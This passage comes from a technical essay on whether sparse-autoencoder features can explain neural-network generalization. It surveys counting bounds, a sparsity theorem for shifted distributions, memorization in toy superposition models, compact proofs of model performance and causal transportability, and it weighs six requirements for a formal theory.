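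If tiling occurs, the latents describe something real, because the circle is in the activations. But the SAE's size and penalty determine how many pieces the circle is split into and where their boundaries fall. A theory of how the network generalizes would then be better if it described the circle rather than its 24 pieces.

### A control that would separate the explanations

Most of these experiments change the SAE, so they don't show what the network contributes. Isolating that contribution requires keeping the text and the SAE's settings fixed and changing only what the network has learned. Using random weights does this crudely, because a random network predicts so badly that nobody can measure whether a latent matters to its predictions. Heap and colleagues therefore treat that measure as meaningful only for the trained models.

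A better comparison would use two trained networks with the same architecture and the same text but different tasks. One could predict the next token, and the other only the part of speech of the current one. On each network, and on a version with random weights, researchers would train several SAEs with different seeds, along with the frozen baselines. They would match latents by their activity on the same tokens, since directions in two separately trained networks aren't comparable. The possible results would mean different things:

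| Where a latent appears | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| In all three networks | The text, or structure that any such network passes on |
| In one seed only, or equally often in the frozen baselines | The SAE |
| In most seeds for both trained networks, but not with random weights | Something both tasks require |
| In most seeds for one trained network only | Something that network learned for its task |

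Latents in the last two rows would still have to pass a causal test. Removing one should change the network's predictions more than removing a baseline latent that fires equally often. Researchers should also compare single-token latents separately, because they are numerous enough that they could hide a difference among the rest.

Parts of this test already exist. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks, and Korznikov and colleagues propose training all three frozen baselines with every new kind of SAE, on the same data and with several seeds. The test would be most informative on the stable latents from Gerasimov and colleagues, whose comparisons all use trained networks. The same procedure could also test the match between latents and susceptibility clusters.

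## Does relying on few features make a network generalize?

Even if a latent passes all of these tests and matches something the trained network uses, we still need a reason to expect a network built from such features to do well on new inputs. A popular reason is simplicity, because a rule that depends on few things has fewer ways to fit the training data by accident. Some theorems support this idea, but they concern different kinds of sparsity, and people often cite a theorem about one kind to support a claim about another.

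A network has few relevant features if its answers depend on the same small set of features for every input. It has few active units if each input activates only a few, though different inputs may activate different ones. It has few weights if most of its connections are zero.

A network can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a network could have one unit for each of its 10,000 training photos, with each unit firing only on its own photo. Only one unit is active at a time, but the network's answers depend on all 10,000 units, and its answer to a new photo is arbitrary. A classifier that depends only on whether a photo shows a cow has one relevant feature, but if the "cow" direction has a component along every coordinate of the activation, the layer that reads it needs a weight for every coordinate.

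The SAE loss rewards few active latents per input. The clearest theorems linking sparsity to generalization assume few relevant features.

### Counting the possible rules

The classical argument, which Anselm Blumer and colleagues developed in the 1980s, counts the rules a learner could have chosen. Let $H$ be a finite set of yes-or-no rules, fixed before the learner sees any data, and suppose one of them is right. Consider a rule that is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The chance that it gets $m$ independent training examples right anyway is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the chance that any of them fits the data is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is below $\delta$ if

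$$m\;\ge\;\frac1\varepsilon\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

With that many examples, every rule in $H$ that fits the data has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Suppose we are given 16,000 features, each present or absent, and allow any rule that uses at most $k$ of them. There are $\binom{16000}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ features and $2^{2^k}$ yes-or-no rules on them. For an error of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, the sample sizes are as follows.

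| $k$ | Log of the number of feature choices | Log of the number of rules on them | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.2 | 5.5 | about 750 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 709.8 | about 15,900 |

Searching through 16,000 features requires relatively few examples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Doubling the features to 32,000 adds about 40 examples for $k=3$. For $k=10$, most of the examples are needed because we allow every possible rule. If we allow only rules that specify whether each of the ten features must be present or absent, about 1,900 examples are enough.

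The proof doesn't use sparsity itself, so any equally large set of rules would have the same guarantee. Sparsity helps only by keeping the set small. The error shrinks roughly like $\ln|H|/m$, much as the Bayesian learner's excess loss in singular learning theory shrinks like $\lambda/n$. Both results cover only new inputs from the training distribution.

### Green, grue and a red pixel

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) extends the counting argument to shifted distributions. It starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald anyone has seen so far is also grue, so the evidence supports "emeralds are grue" just as well as "emeralds are green". Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as needlessly complicated, because people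 who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue, then green) would find green complicated. They'd have to define it as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards".

Aaronson and colleagues give a machine-learning version. A network is trained to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo. The network might have learned to detect cats, or to detect cats when the pixel is red and dogs when it isn't. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they give opposite answers on every cat or dog photo where the pixel is yellow.

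Their solution is to assume that the world is already divided into features, such as the channels of sight and hearing, and to prefer rules that use few of them. In their model of the puzzle, the features are the time $t$ and whether the stone is an emerald, $e$. "Green" uses only $e$, while "grue" uses both.

This depends entirely on which features we start with. If we replace $e$ with a feature $e'$ that equals $e$ before 2030 and its opposite afterwards, then "grue" uses only $e'$, and "green" needs both $e'$ and $t$. This is Goodman's reply again, and we can't answer it with the theorem, because its features are given in advance.

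Let $f$ be the true rule and $h$ the learned one, each using at most $k$ of $n$ features, and let $A$ be the set of features that either rule uses. The first main theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over

$$m\;\ge\; C\,\frac{d+k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac1{\delta\varepsilon}$$

training examples, every such $h$ that fits them has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution in which the features in $A$ have the same joint distribution as in training. Here $C$ is a constant. The number $d$ is the VC dimension of the rules on $k$ features, the size of the largest set of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way. It replaces the logarithm of the number of rules, which may be infinite.

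The proof adds one step to the classical proof. Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features in $A$. If the joint distribution of those features stays the same, $h$ and $f$ disagree as rarely as before, no matter how much everything else changes.

This improves on earlier bounds, which required that no rule in the class could distinguish the training distribution from the new one. A colour change in one irrelevant pixel is enough to make those bounds useless, but it does not weaken this result if neither rule uses the pixel.

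In the cow classifier, the rules "there is a cow" and "there is grass" each use one feature, so preferring fewer features doesn't favor either one. If the network learned the grass rule, $A$ contains both features. These always occur together in training but not on a beach, so the theorem rightly gives no guarantee there. Checking each feature's frequency separately wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose half the training photos show a cow on grass and half show neither, while half the new photos show only a cow and half show only grass. Each feature still appears in half the photos, but the grass rule is now wrong every time.

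### How much overlap is enough

Requiring identical distributions is strict, so the next theorem relaxes it. Let $D_A$ and $D'_A$ be the training and new distributions of the features in $A$, and define

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\inf_{E:\;D'_A(E)\ge\varepsilon}\;\frac{D_A(E)}{D'_A(E)} .$$

The infimum is over all events $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$ in the new distribution. If $\rho(\varepsilon)\ge r$, each of these events was at least $r$ times as probable in training as it is in the new distribution. A rule that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of new inputs must then have been wrong on a share of at least $r\varepsilon$ of the training distribution, and enough training examples would have exposed it. The number of examples needed is the same as without the change in distribution, except that $r\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon$.

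Suppose cows without grass make up 20% of the new photos and 2% of the training photos. Then $r$ is at most 0.1. If it is exactly 0.1, the guarantee for a rule on three features requires about 7,500 examples instead of 750. If no training photo shows a cow without grass, $r$ is zero and there is no guarantee. The theorem makes precise the fairly common-sense requirement that the training data contain some examples of every relevant combination.

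It also assumes that some sparse rule is exactly right. When none is, Aaronson and colleagues bound the error on new data by

$$\frac{\text{opt}+\text{joint}}{r}+\varepsilon,$$

where "opt" is the lowest training error that any rule in the class can reach and "joint" is the lowest possible sum of training and new error for a single rule. The required number of examples now grows like $1/(r\varepsilon)^2$. If opt is 2%, joint is 5% and $r$ is 0.1, the bound is above 70%, which is worse than guessing. Small imperfections are thus costly when the overlap is poor.

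Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with US census data. They trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict whether Californians earn more than $50,000, then tested it on Texans. The data had 711 columns, 287 of them from the features usually used for this task. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives both income groups equal weight.

| Columns used | California, held out | Texas |
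|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| 102 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| 311 | 0.877 | 0.865 |
| 604 | 0.877 | 0.854 |
| 672 | 0.877 | 0.829 |
| 702 | 0.876 | 0.773 |

Adding columns beyond the first hundred hardly changes accuracy in California but lowers it by almost ten points in Texas. An ordinary held-out test would not have shown this drop. The denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the states, as the theory suggests.

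However, the L1 penalty limits the size of the weights as well as their number. More than half of the fall in Texas happens between 672 and 702 columns, where the number of columns barely changes but the penalty becomes 200 times weaker. Large weights may therefore cause much of the fall. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association. They compared the columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns the columns' joint distribution, and they don't know which columns the true rule uses.

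### What happens when the features are latents

Neural networks rarely receive their features in separate coordinates. If we rotate the input, a rule that used one coordinate may use all of them, although nothing of substance has changed. Aaronson and colleagues therefore also study rules of the form

$$f(x)=g(Wx),$$

where $W$ reduces the $n$ coordinates of $x$ to $k$ numbers. They call such a rule a subspace junta. The same guarantees hold if the part of the input that lies in the subspaces used by the learned and true rules has a similar enough distribution in both data sets.

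Finding a subspace takes more data than choosing features from a list, and sometimes no finite amount guarantees generalization. Suppose $g$ alternates between 0 and 1 at every whole number. Even with $g$ fixed, we can fit any labels on arbitrarily many suitably placed points by changing the direction of a unit vector $W$. For well-behaved rules, including ReLU classifiers of fixed size, the VC dimension is finite but grows in proportion to $n$. This growth is unavoidable, because linear classifiers through the origin already have VC dimension $n$. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, so these linear classifiers have VC dimension 2,304, compared with $3\ln 16{,}000\approx29$ for choosing three features from a list of 16,000.

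This difference suggests a good argument for SAEs. Training an SAE takes many activations, as the bounds on dictionary learning show, but no labels. If the SAE produced the right features, someone could learn a rule that uses only a few of them from very few labelled examples, and the rule would transfer to any distribution with enough overlap on those features. Aaronson and colleagues don't apply their theorem to SAEs, and several of its assumptions are doubtful for SAEs.

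The theorem applies only if the list of features doesn't depend on the training sample. A published SAE can meet this condition when someone trains a new classifier on its latents. It doesn't meet the condition when we want to explain the network's own generalization, because the SAE learned from activations shaped by the network's training data. We would then have to count every dictionary that could have resulted. The true rule must also be sparse in the listed features, which feature absorption can prevent. For example, the rule "starts with S" uses one feature, but expressing it in latents may take the S latent plus a separate latent for "short" and for every other word that the S latent misses.

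Latents have continuous strengths, so we can't count rules as in the example with 16,000 features. This is the least serious difficulty, since a weighted sum of $k$ latents with a threshold has a VC dimension of only $k+1$. Continuous strengths also make overlap harder to achieve, because $r$ can fall to zero if a latent fires on the same share of inputs as before but at strengths that never occurred in training.

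The dictionary is also incomplete, and GPT-4's losses with reconstructed activations show that a network's answers depend partly on what the SAE leaves out. Even with a complete dictionary, $k$ wouldn't be 40 for an SAE with 40 active latents, because a language model uses different latents for different texts. Over all inputs, its answers may depend on most of the dictionary.

The assumptions are most plausible for a narrow task with a small classifier on top. If they hold, the theory predicts that latents help when labels are scarce and, given enough overlap, when the inputs shift. In the probing experiments on language models, latents gave neither advantage on average. These results are consistent with the theorem, and suggest that the latents didn't make the right rule sparse enough or that the relevant latents behaved differently on the new inputs.

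### Bounds from inactive neurons and missing weights

The number of active units does appear in some generalization bounds, though the units are the network's own neurons. Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, study ReLU networks. On any one input, many neurons output zero, so only a smaller subnetwork affects the answer. If the inactive neurons stay inactive when we change the weights slightly, the output can't change as much as the full network's size would suggest. Robustness of this kind leads to a bound on the error for new inputs, which has three parts:

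- the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right only narrowly;
- a penalty for training examples on which too few neurons are safely inactive;
- a term that grows with the distance between the trained weights and a reference network chosen without the training data used in the bound.

A neuron counts as safely inactive only if its input is far enough below zero, so counting zeros isn't enough. Muthukumar and Sulam tested the bound on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For networks with one hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 neurons, the bound guaranteed an error below 100% only at a width of 100, and only when the reference network had trained on 5% of the data. Wider networks had a smaller share of stable active connections, which helps explain why the bound didn't get drastically worse with width.

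The sparsity in this theory can't easily come from an SAE. The SAE's latents are outside the network, so making them sparser doesn't change how the network's output responds to a change in its weights. The bound also assumes that new inputs come from the training distribution.

Counting weights gives yet another bound. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, show that the gap between training error and error on new inputs is at most of order

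$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,s}{N}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $L$ is the number of layers, $s$ the number of nonzero weights and $N$ the number of training examples. They measure both errors with a loss that also penalises narrow successes. Suppose a network has 10 layers, a billion weights and a billion training examples. If we ignore the constants and logarithms, the bound is about 3.2 when every weight is nonzero, which is useless, and 0.1 when only a million are. Nong and Ledent also handle weights that are small but not exactly zero. A sparse set of latents doesn't tell us $s$, however, because a network with no zero weights at all can have activations that an SAE describes with a few latents.

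### When learning sparse features makes things worse

The upper bounds don't show whether a sparser network does better than a denser one trained on the same data. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini et al., 2022) found cases where it does worse. The paper compares two ways to train a fully connected network, in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. In lazy training, the initial weights are so large that each neuron hardly changes, and the network combines the random features it started with. In feature learning, the initial weights are small or training penalises large ones, so the neurons adapt to the data and end up pointing in a limited number of directions, at most about as many as there are training examples.

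Their first task was to learn a random smooth function from $n$ points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, using one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The error falls like $n^{-\beta}$, and for a sufficiently smooth function they derived

$$\beta_{\text{lazy}}=2+\frac{2}{d-1},\qquad \beta_{\text{feature}}=1+\frac{3}{d-1}.$$

| Dimension $d$ | Lazy training | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
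| 5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Very large | about 2 | about 1 |

In five dimensions, ten times as much data divides the error by about 320 with lazy training but by only about 56 with feature learning. For rough functions, the error falls at the same rate under both as data increases. The derivation isn't fully rigorous, but simulations supported it.

The simplest example is a function that equals 1 everywhere on a circle. It depends on no feature of the input at all, yet a network of this type needs many neurons to represent it well, because its neurons have no constant term. Three neurons in evenly spaced directions produce the output

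$$\sum_{j=0}^{2}\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(x-120^\circ j)\big),$$

which varies between 0.87 and 1 as the angle $x$ changes. With more evenly spaced neurons and suitable scaling, the ripples shrink, and they vanish only for a continuous spread in every direction. A sparse set of neurons leaves kinks, and the kinks cause errors between the training points. So few relevant features in the task don't imply that few neurons are best.

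Petrini and colleagues then trained fully connected networks on three standard image collections. Lazy training gave lower test errors on all of them. The researchers suspected that the sparse networks were too sensitive to smooth distortions, which move parts of an image slightly without changing what it shows. To test this, they measured how much the output changed under such distortions, relative to random noise of the same size. The lazy networks were consistently less sensitive, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove that sensitivity caused the sparse networks' higher errors.

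Feature learning did help these networks ignore uninformative pixels at the edges of images, and earlier work had shown that it performs clearly better when the answer depends on only a few directions in the input. Modern image networks with convolutional layers also benefit from feature learning, and they become less sensitive to distortions as they train. Petrini and colleagues say this success still lacks a sufficient explanation.

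Sparsity therefore seems to help when the network can express the task with a few of the units it can form, and to hurt when the task varies smoothly in a way that those units represent badly. A similar mismatch occurs when an SAE covers a circle with many narrow latents. But the experiments concern sparsity in the network itself, rather than in a description of it such as an SAE, so they don't show that a network with a sparse SAE dictionary will generalize badly.

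### Features that are single training examples

A network can also use sparsity to memorise. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) studied this with the toy networks from the earlier work on superposition. The input had 10,000 features, each absent 99.9% of the time, and the network had to compress it to two numbers and rebuild it. The earlier work used unlimited training data, but Henighan and colleagues used a fixed set of $T$ examples.

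With few examples, the directions of the features looked disordered. But a plot of the two numbers that the network computed for each training example showed a regular polygon with $T$ corners. The network had stored examples instead of features in superposition. With many examples, it stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Between these regimes, the error on new data rose before it fell, a pattern called double descent.

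Memorised examples suit superposition very well, because two training examples never occur together. Henighan and colleagues suggest that a language model could memorise passages of text in the same way, though they call their investigation very preliminary and don't know whether their findings apply to real models.

They invited outside researchers to repeat the work. Adam Jermyn found the same regimes, but his networks switched to general features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original. He also varied how rare the features were and found that networks learned them once each had appeared about ten times in the data, though this pattern was less clean in networks with more dimensions. When he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored that example and four general features instead of five general features. In *More findings on memorization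 and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn found double descent with ten times fewer features and with other loss functions.

In Anthropic's later *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn and two members of the original team report that the confusing middle regime was a failure of optimization. When they tried a range of learning rates, the memorising solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. As the data grew, this solution stored clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. The team presents these results as preliminary, but they imply that for data sets between roughly 10,000 and 500,000 examples, the original networks learned general features even though memorising would have fitted the training data better. The way training searched for a solution, and not the loss alone, must have favoured the features that generalize.

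An SAE trained on such a memorising network could reach a very low loss with one latent for each training example, much as in Gao and colleagues' extreme case. Researchers would have to test the latents on suitable new examples to distinguish them from general features, which would fire on those examples too.

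## What a formal account would have to state, and whether it is within reach

A theory connecting features to generalization would have to distinguish a network that memorised its training examples from one that learned general features, without testing either on new inputs. No existing theory does this for a language model, but several meet part of this requirement.

### Six requirements

A formal account needs a definition of a feature that doesn't mention the SAE, because otherwise nobody could show that an SAE had found the wrong features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that interpretability researchers call features: single neurons, directions in activation space, elements of an SAE's dictionary, and parts of a circuit. A more useful definition would refer to the network's computation. It might count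 a direction as a feature if changing the activation along it changes the output on a stated set of inputs. We can test this definition by checking whether it ever rejects a latent. In the cow classifier that relies on grass, the definition should reject the "cow" direction even if the dictionary has a perfect latent for it.

The features must also be identifiable up to stated symmetries. If two equally good descriptions of a network imply different behaviour on new inputs, we have no prediction. Joshi and colleagues add that the amount of ambiguity we can accept depends on the task. A linear classifier works just as well after any invertible linear change of coordinates. Steering may need only the right subspace, but editing a single fact requires the individual directions, as does a theory that counts how many features a rule uses. We can test identifiability by checking whether SAEs trained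 with different seeds agree up to the stated symmetries, and current ones don't.

An account of training has to explain how particular data produce the features, so that the theory also applies to networks nobody has trained yet. To test it, researchers would change the training data, predict which features will appear, and only then train the network. The bracket experiment by Wang and Murfet comes closest to this. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that newer models are harder to account for, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from the results of its own actions and so helps produce its own training data. A theory that takes the data as fixed wouldn't cover this.

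The prediction about generalization has to name the shifted distribution. "This network generalizes well" means little by itself, because any imperfect network fails on a distribution that consists only of its mistakes. In a proper test, researchers would specify the distribution, the predicted performance and the margin of error before measuring the result.

The theory must also control the reconstruction error, since the network's answers depend partly on what the dictionary leaves out. Researchers can check this by comparing the error's predicted effect on the network's loss with its actual effect.

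Finally, researchers have to be able to estimate the relevant quantities on large models, because an exact definition can still be useless in practice. For example, Ji and colleagues found that the standard settings for estimating the learning coefficient failed on a model with a billion weights. A reasonable test of an estimate is whether different methods give the same answer.

### From reconstruction error to the network's loss

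A simple inequality shows how these parts would fit together. Let $h(x)$ be the activation for input $x$ and $\hat h(x)$ its reconstruction. Write $\ell_x(u)$ for the network's loss on input $x$ when we give its later layers the activation $u$. Suppose that this loss changes by at most $L$ per unit change in activation:

$$|\ell_x(u)-\ell_x(v)|\le L\,\|u-v\|.$$

If we set $u=h(x)$ and $v=\hat h(x)$ and average over a distribution $Q$, we get

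$$\mathbb E_Q\big[\ell_x(h(x))\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E_Q\big[\ell_x(\hat h(x))\big]+L\,\mathbb E_Q\|h(x)-\hat h(x)\| .$$

The left side is the network's loss on $Q$. The right side is its loss with reconstructed activations, plus a term for the SAE's reconstruction error.

Features matter for the loss with reconstructed activations, because each reconstruction is determined by a short list of latents and their strengths. If the later layers combined these latents by a simple rule, we could work out the loss from the rule and how often each combination of latents occurs in $Q$. If the rule also used few latents, we could use the theorem of Aaronson, Lee and Li to bound the error on $Q$, provided $Q$ overlaps enough with the training data. We would then need a theory of training to predict whether another network will learn the same rule.

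Training an SAE controls neither term on $Q$. A small reconstruction error on the SAE's training distribution, $P$, does not constrain the error on inputs that $P$ never produces, as with the merged cow-and-grass latent. The network's loss with reconstructed activations depends on the later layers and the correct answers, and the ordinary SAE loss includes neither. End-to-end training takes the later layers into account, but only on $P$.

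Researchers could measure the average reconstruction error on a sample of unlabeled inputs from $Q$. If they also had the labels, they could measure the loss with reconstructed activations, but then they could measure the network's real loss too and wouldn't need the inequality. The inequality is useful only if a theory lets us calculate or bound the loss with reconstructed activations without testing the network on $Q$.

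The allowance can also be too large to be informative. Suppose activations have length 1 and the SAE misses 15% of their squared length, about what Nelson and colleagues measured on Pythia-160M. The average error is then at most 0.39. If $L$ were 10, the allowance could reach 3.9, more than a third of the 10.8 loss of a model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens.

The true effect may be far smaller, because $L$ describes the direction in which the loss is most sensitive. If the loss changes quickly along one direction and not at all along the others, an error with no component along that direction does not change the loss, however large the error is, so we need to know the error's direction.

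### What the dictionary leaves out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error in published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fit linear predictions of the error on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested the predictions on the rest.

The error was surprisingly predictable. A weighted sum of an activation's coordinates usually explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. A linear map from the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the error vector itself, depending on the SAE. Small and large SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens.

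Missing features would produce this pattern. Suppose an activation is $(a,b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and the SAE reconstructs only $a$. The error is $(0,b)$, which is a linear function of the activation. Its squared length is $b^2$, which equals $b$, so it is linear too. A larger dictionary could include the missing feature.

In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the rest of the error, which no linear map predicts, stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, for a fixed number of active latents. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries will reduce the reconstruction error only down to a floor. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that their scaling curve fitted best with a constant term.

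This nonlinear error probably contains fewer missing features than the linear part. A new SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These modest gaps suggest that the two parts differ, but they don't establish what the nonlinear part is.

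Restoring either part of the error to the reconstruction recovered roughly as much of the network's loss as its size would suggest, so the nonlinear part isn't just harmless noise. A slower and more accurate encoder cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, but almost none of that reduction came from the nonlinear part. SAEs from earlier parts of the network predicted up to about 10% of the error.

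Engels and colleagues also cite Wes Gurnee's finding that SAE errors damaged a network's predictions more than random changes of the same length. In follow-up studies they cite, the difference disappeared when researchers compared SAE errors with changes that pointed from one real activation towards another. SAE errors and ordinary differences between activations therefore both seem to lie in directions that the network is sensitive to, so an estimate of $L$ from purely random directions would be too low.

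All of the text in these experiments came from the Pile, a large and varied collection, so the results describe the error on fairly ordinary text. A linear map that predicts the error on such text might fail on a shifted distribution, especially if the new inputs contain features that were rare in the Pile.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Some researchers have already derived bounds on a network's performance from an explanation of how it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved statements of the form

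$$\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[\text{score}(x)\big]\ge b$$

for a named distribution $D$. We can always prove such a statement for a finite set of inputs by running the network on all of them. That gives the exact score, but the proof is as long as the full computation. If we understand the network, we should be able to skip most of the work and still get a good bound.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

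Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that rely on this explanation to different degrees. The table shows four of them.

| Proof | Computing operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation, with careful error estimates | 2 million | 70.2% |
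| Use the full explanation, with cruder error estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof with three different numbers works because attention takes a weighted average over the four positions, so if the network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

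The shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy because they make worst-case assumptions wherever the explanation is incomplete. For example, to bound the minimum of a sum of two terms that depend on the same number, we could minimise each term separately. But the two minima may require different values of that number, so the resulting bound can be lower than the sum can ever be. The careful estimates reduce this gap by first separating out the part of a term that depends on the shared number. One of the crudest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%.

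An important advantage of this approach over the recovery theorems is that nobody has to establish that the explanation uses the network's true features, because an inaccurate explanation gives a weak bound, not a false one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore proposes using compact proofs to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. Consistent with this, Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern in the explanation.

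The proofs also apply to the whole specified input distribution, which here includes every possible input. Gross and colleagues say the proofs would need little change for other distributions. For a language model, though, someone would first have to define the distribution mathematically, and no such definition exists for "legal contracts".

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the method to learned dictionaries. It starts with a crosscoder that reconstructs every layer of a network from one set of latents. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error at layer $l$, and the layer can stretch differences by a factor of at most $K_l$, then

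$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l .$$

Here $\delta_l$ is the error introduced by using the crosscoder's description of that layer. Applying the formula layer by layer gives a bound for the whole network without a hand-written explanation. The need for such an explanation had been the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models.

Part of $\delta_l$ comes from interactions between latents. Suppose one latent contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −1. Separately, they would produce outputs of 2 and 0, which add up to 2, but together they produce 1. A description that treats latents independently will therefore be wrong even if the dictionary reconstructs each activation perfectly.

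The experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. On average, the strongest latent accounted for only 30% of the total contributions to a neuron. A penalty on the other latents raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. In the layer shown, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered when only the strongest latent at each neuron was kept. An ordinary crosscoder preserved 10%. So researchers can train dictionaries that are much easier to reason about.

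However, the bound for the whole model is still useless. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports informative bounds only for single layers of neurons. Even without worst-case assumptions, the quality of the reconstruction fell with depth, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. A score of 1 means the reconstruction does no damage to the model's predictions, and 0 means it does as much damage as zeroing the layer.

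### When a finding carries over

Causal theory addresses the more modest question of when we should expect an intervention's effect on one set of inputs to be the same on another. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed conditions for this, which they call transportability, and Joshi and colleagues propose applying them to neural networks.

Suppose removing a latent lowers a model's refusal rate by 40 percentage points on English requests and by 10 points on French ones. If 90% of the test requests are in English, the average effect is 37 points. If only half of the requests in deployment are in English, we should expect 25 points:

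$$0.5\times40+0.5\times10=25 .$$

This prediction requires the effect within each language to stay the same. It would fail if the deployed model also faced a new type of jailbreak that changed the effect. And if some requests were in Swahili, which the researchers hadn't tested, they couldn't complete the calculation. Under the causal approach, we have to state such assumptions openly, but we still need some reason to believe them.

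Joshi and colleagues also distinguish three types of evidence. Finding that a latent is active when a model refuses shows an association. Finding that changing the latent changes the refusal rate shows that the intervention has an effect on the tested prompts. A claim that the latent would have changed the answer to one particular prompt is a counterfactual, and needs assumptions about what else stays fixed. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This figure is only a rough guide, because the judgements depend on how one reads words like "encodes".

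They connect failures on new data to missing identifiability. For example, sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown set of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, they recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. Researchers can see from the theory that they need to collect pairs in which only one of the two changes.

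Joshi and colleagues say that the poor performance of SAE probes on shifted data was predictable, again because the training data didn't determine which features should carry over. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after the results were known, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict such failures in advance. They also leave open whether transportability can predict which prompts an edit to a model's knowledge will affect.

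### How far each theory gets

The table compares the five main approaches with the six requirements.

| Requirement | Dictionary learning | Singular learning theory | Theorems on sparse rules | Compact proofs | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a feature | A direction that generated the data | Only responses of components | Takes the features as given | Doesn't need one | A variable that an intervention can change |
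| Identifiability | Proved for sparse, varied data | No | No | Doesn't need it | Proved when concepts vary separately |
| Account of training | No | Yes, for a Bayesian learner | Only that the rule fits the data | No | No |
| Named shifted distribution | No | Only in small experiments | Yes, with enough overlap | Yes, for toy networks | Conditions exist, but lack advance tests |
| Reconstruction error | Bounded on new data of the same kind | No | No | Bounded, but uselessly in deep networks | No |
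| Large models | Only agreement between runs | Partly | No | No | Interventions yes, conditions no |

Each requirement has at least a partial answer, but the answers can't be combined directly. The theorems of dictionary learning concern directions in activation space, while susceptibilities have so far been used to describe whole components such as attention heads. Combining them would require showing how a change in the data affects an individual direction, and then how that direction affects the loss on $Q$. Recovery is also easiest when features are sparse and vary independently, but real concepts such as "dog" and "labrador" don't vary independently.

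Compact proofs come closest to connecting an explanation with performance. Because they don't explain training, they are better suited to certifying a finished model than to predicting what a developer's next change to the data will do.

### Why it may not be possible

All of these approaches work best when a network has clean parts, and large networks may not have them. Even Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who want a theory of this kind, expect learned programs to often behave like "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics". For instance, a network might recognise legal text through thousands of small cues, with no single feature for "legal". We could describe each cue correctly and still have no description short enough to help us predict what happens when half the cues are missing.

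The network that finds the largest of four numbers is an unusually favourable case. One pattern in its attention scores is about 600 times stronger than the next, so a very short description captures almost everything about them. Yet Gross and colleagues couldn't find a much shorter way to verify the part of the network that copies numbers. They also replaced several matrices with close approximations, but the worst-case bound on the product's error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless.

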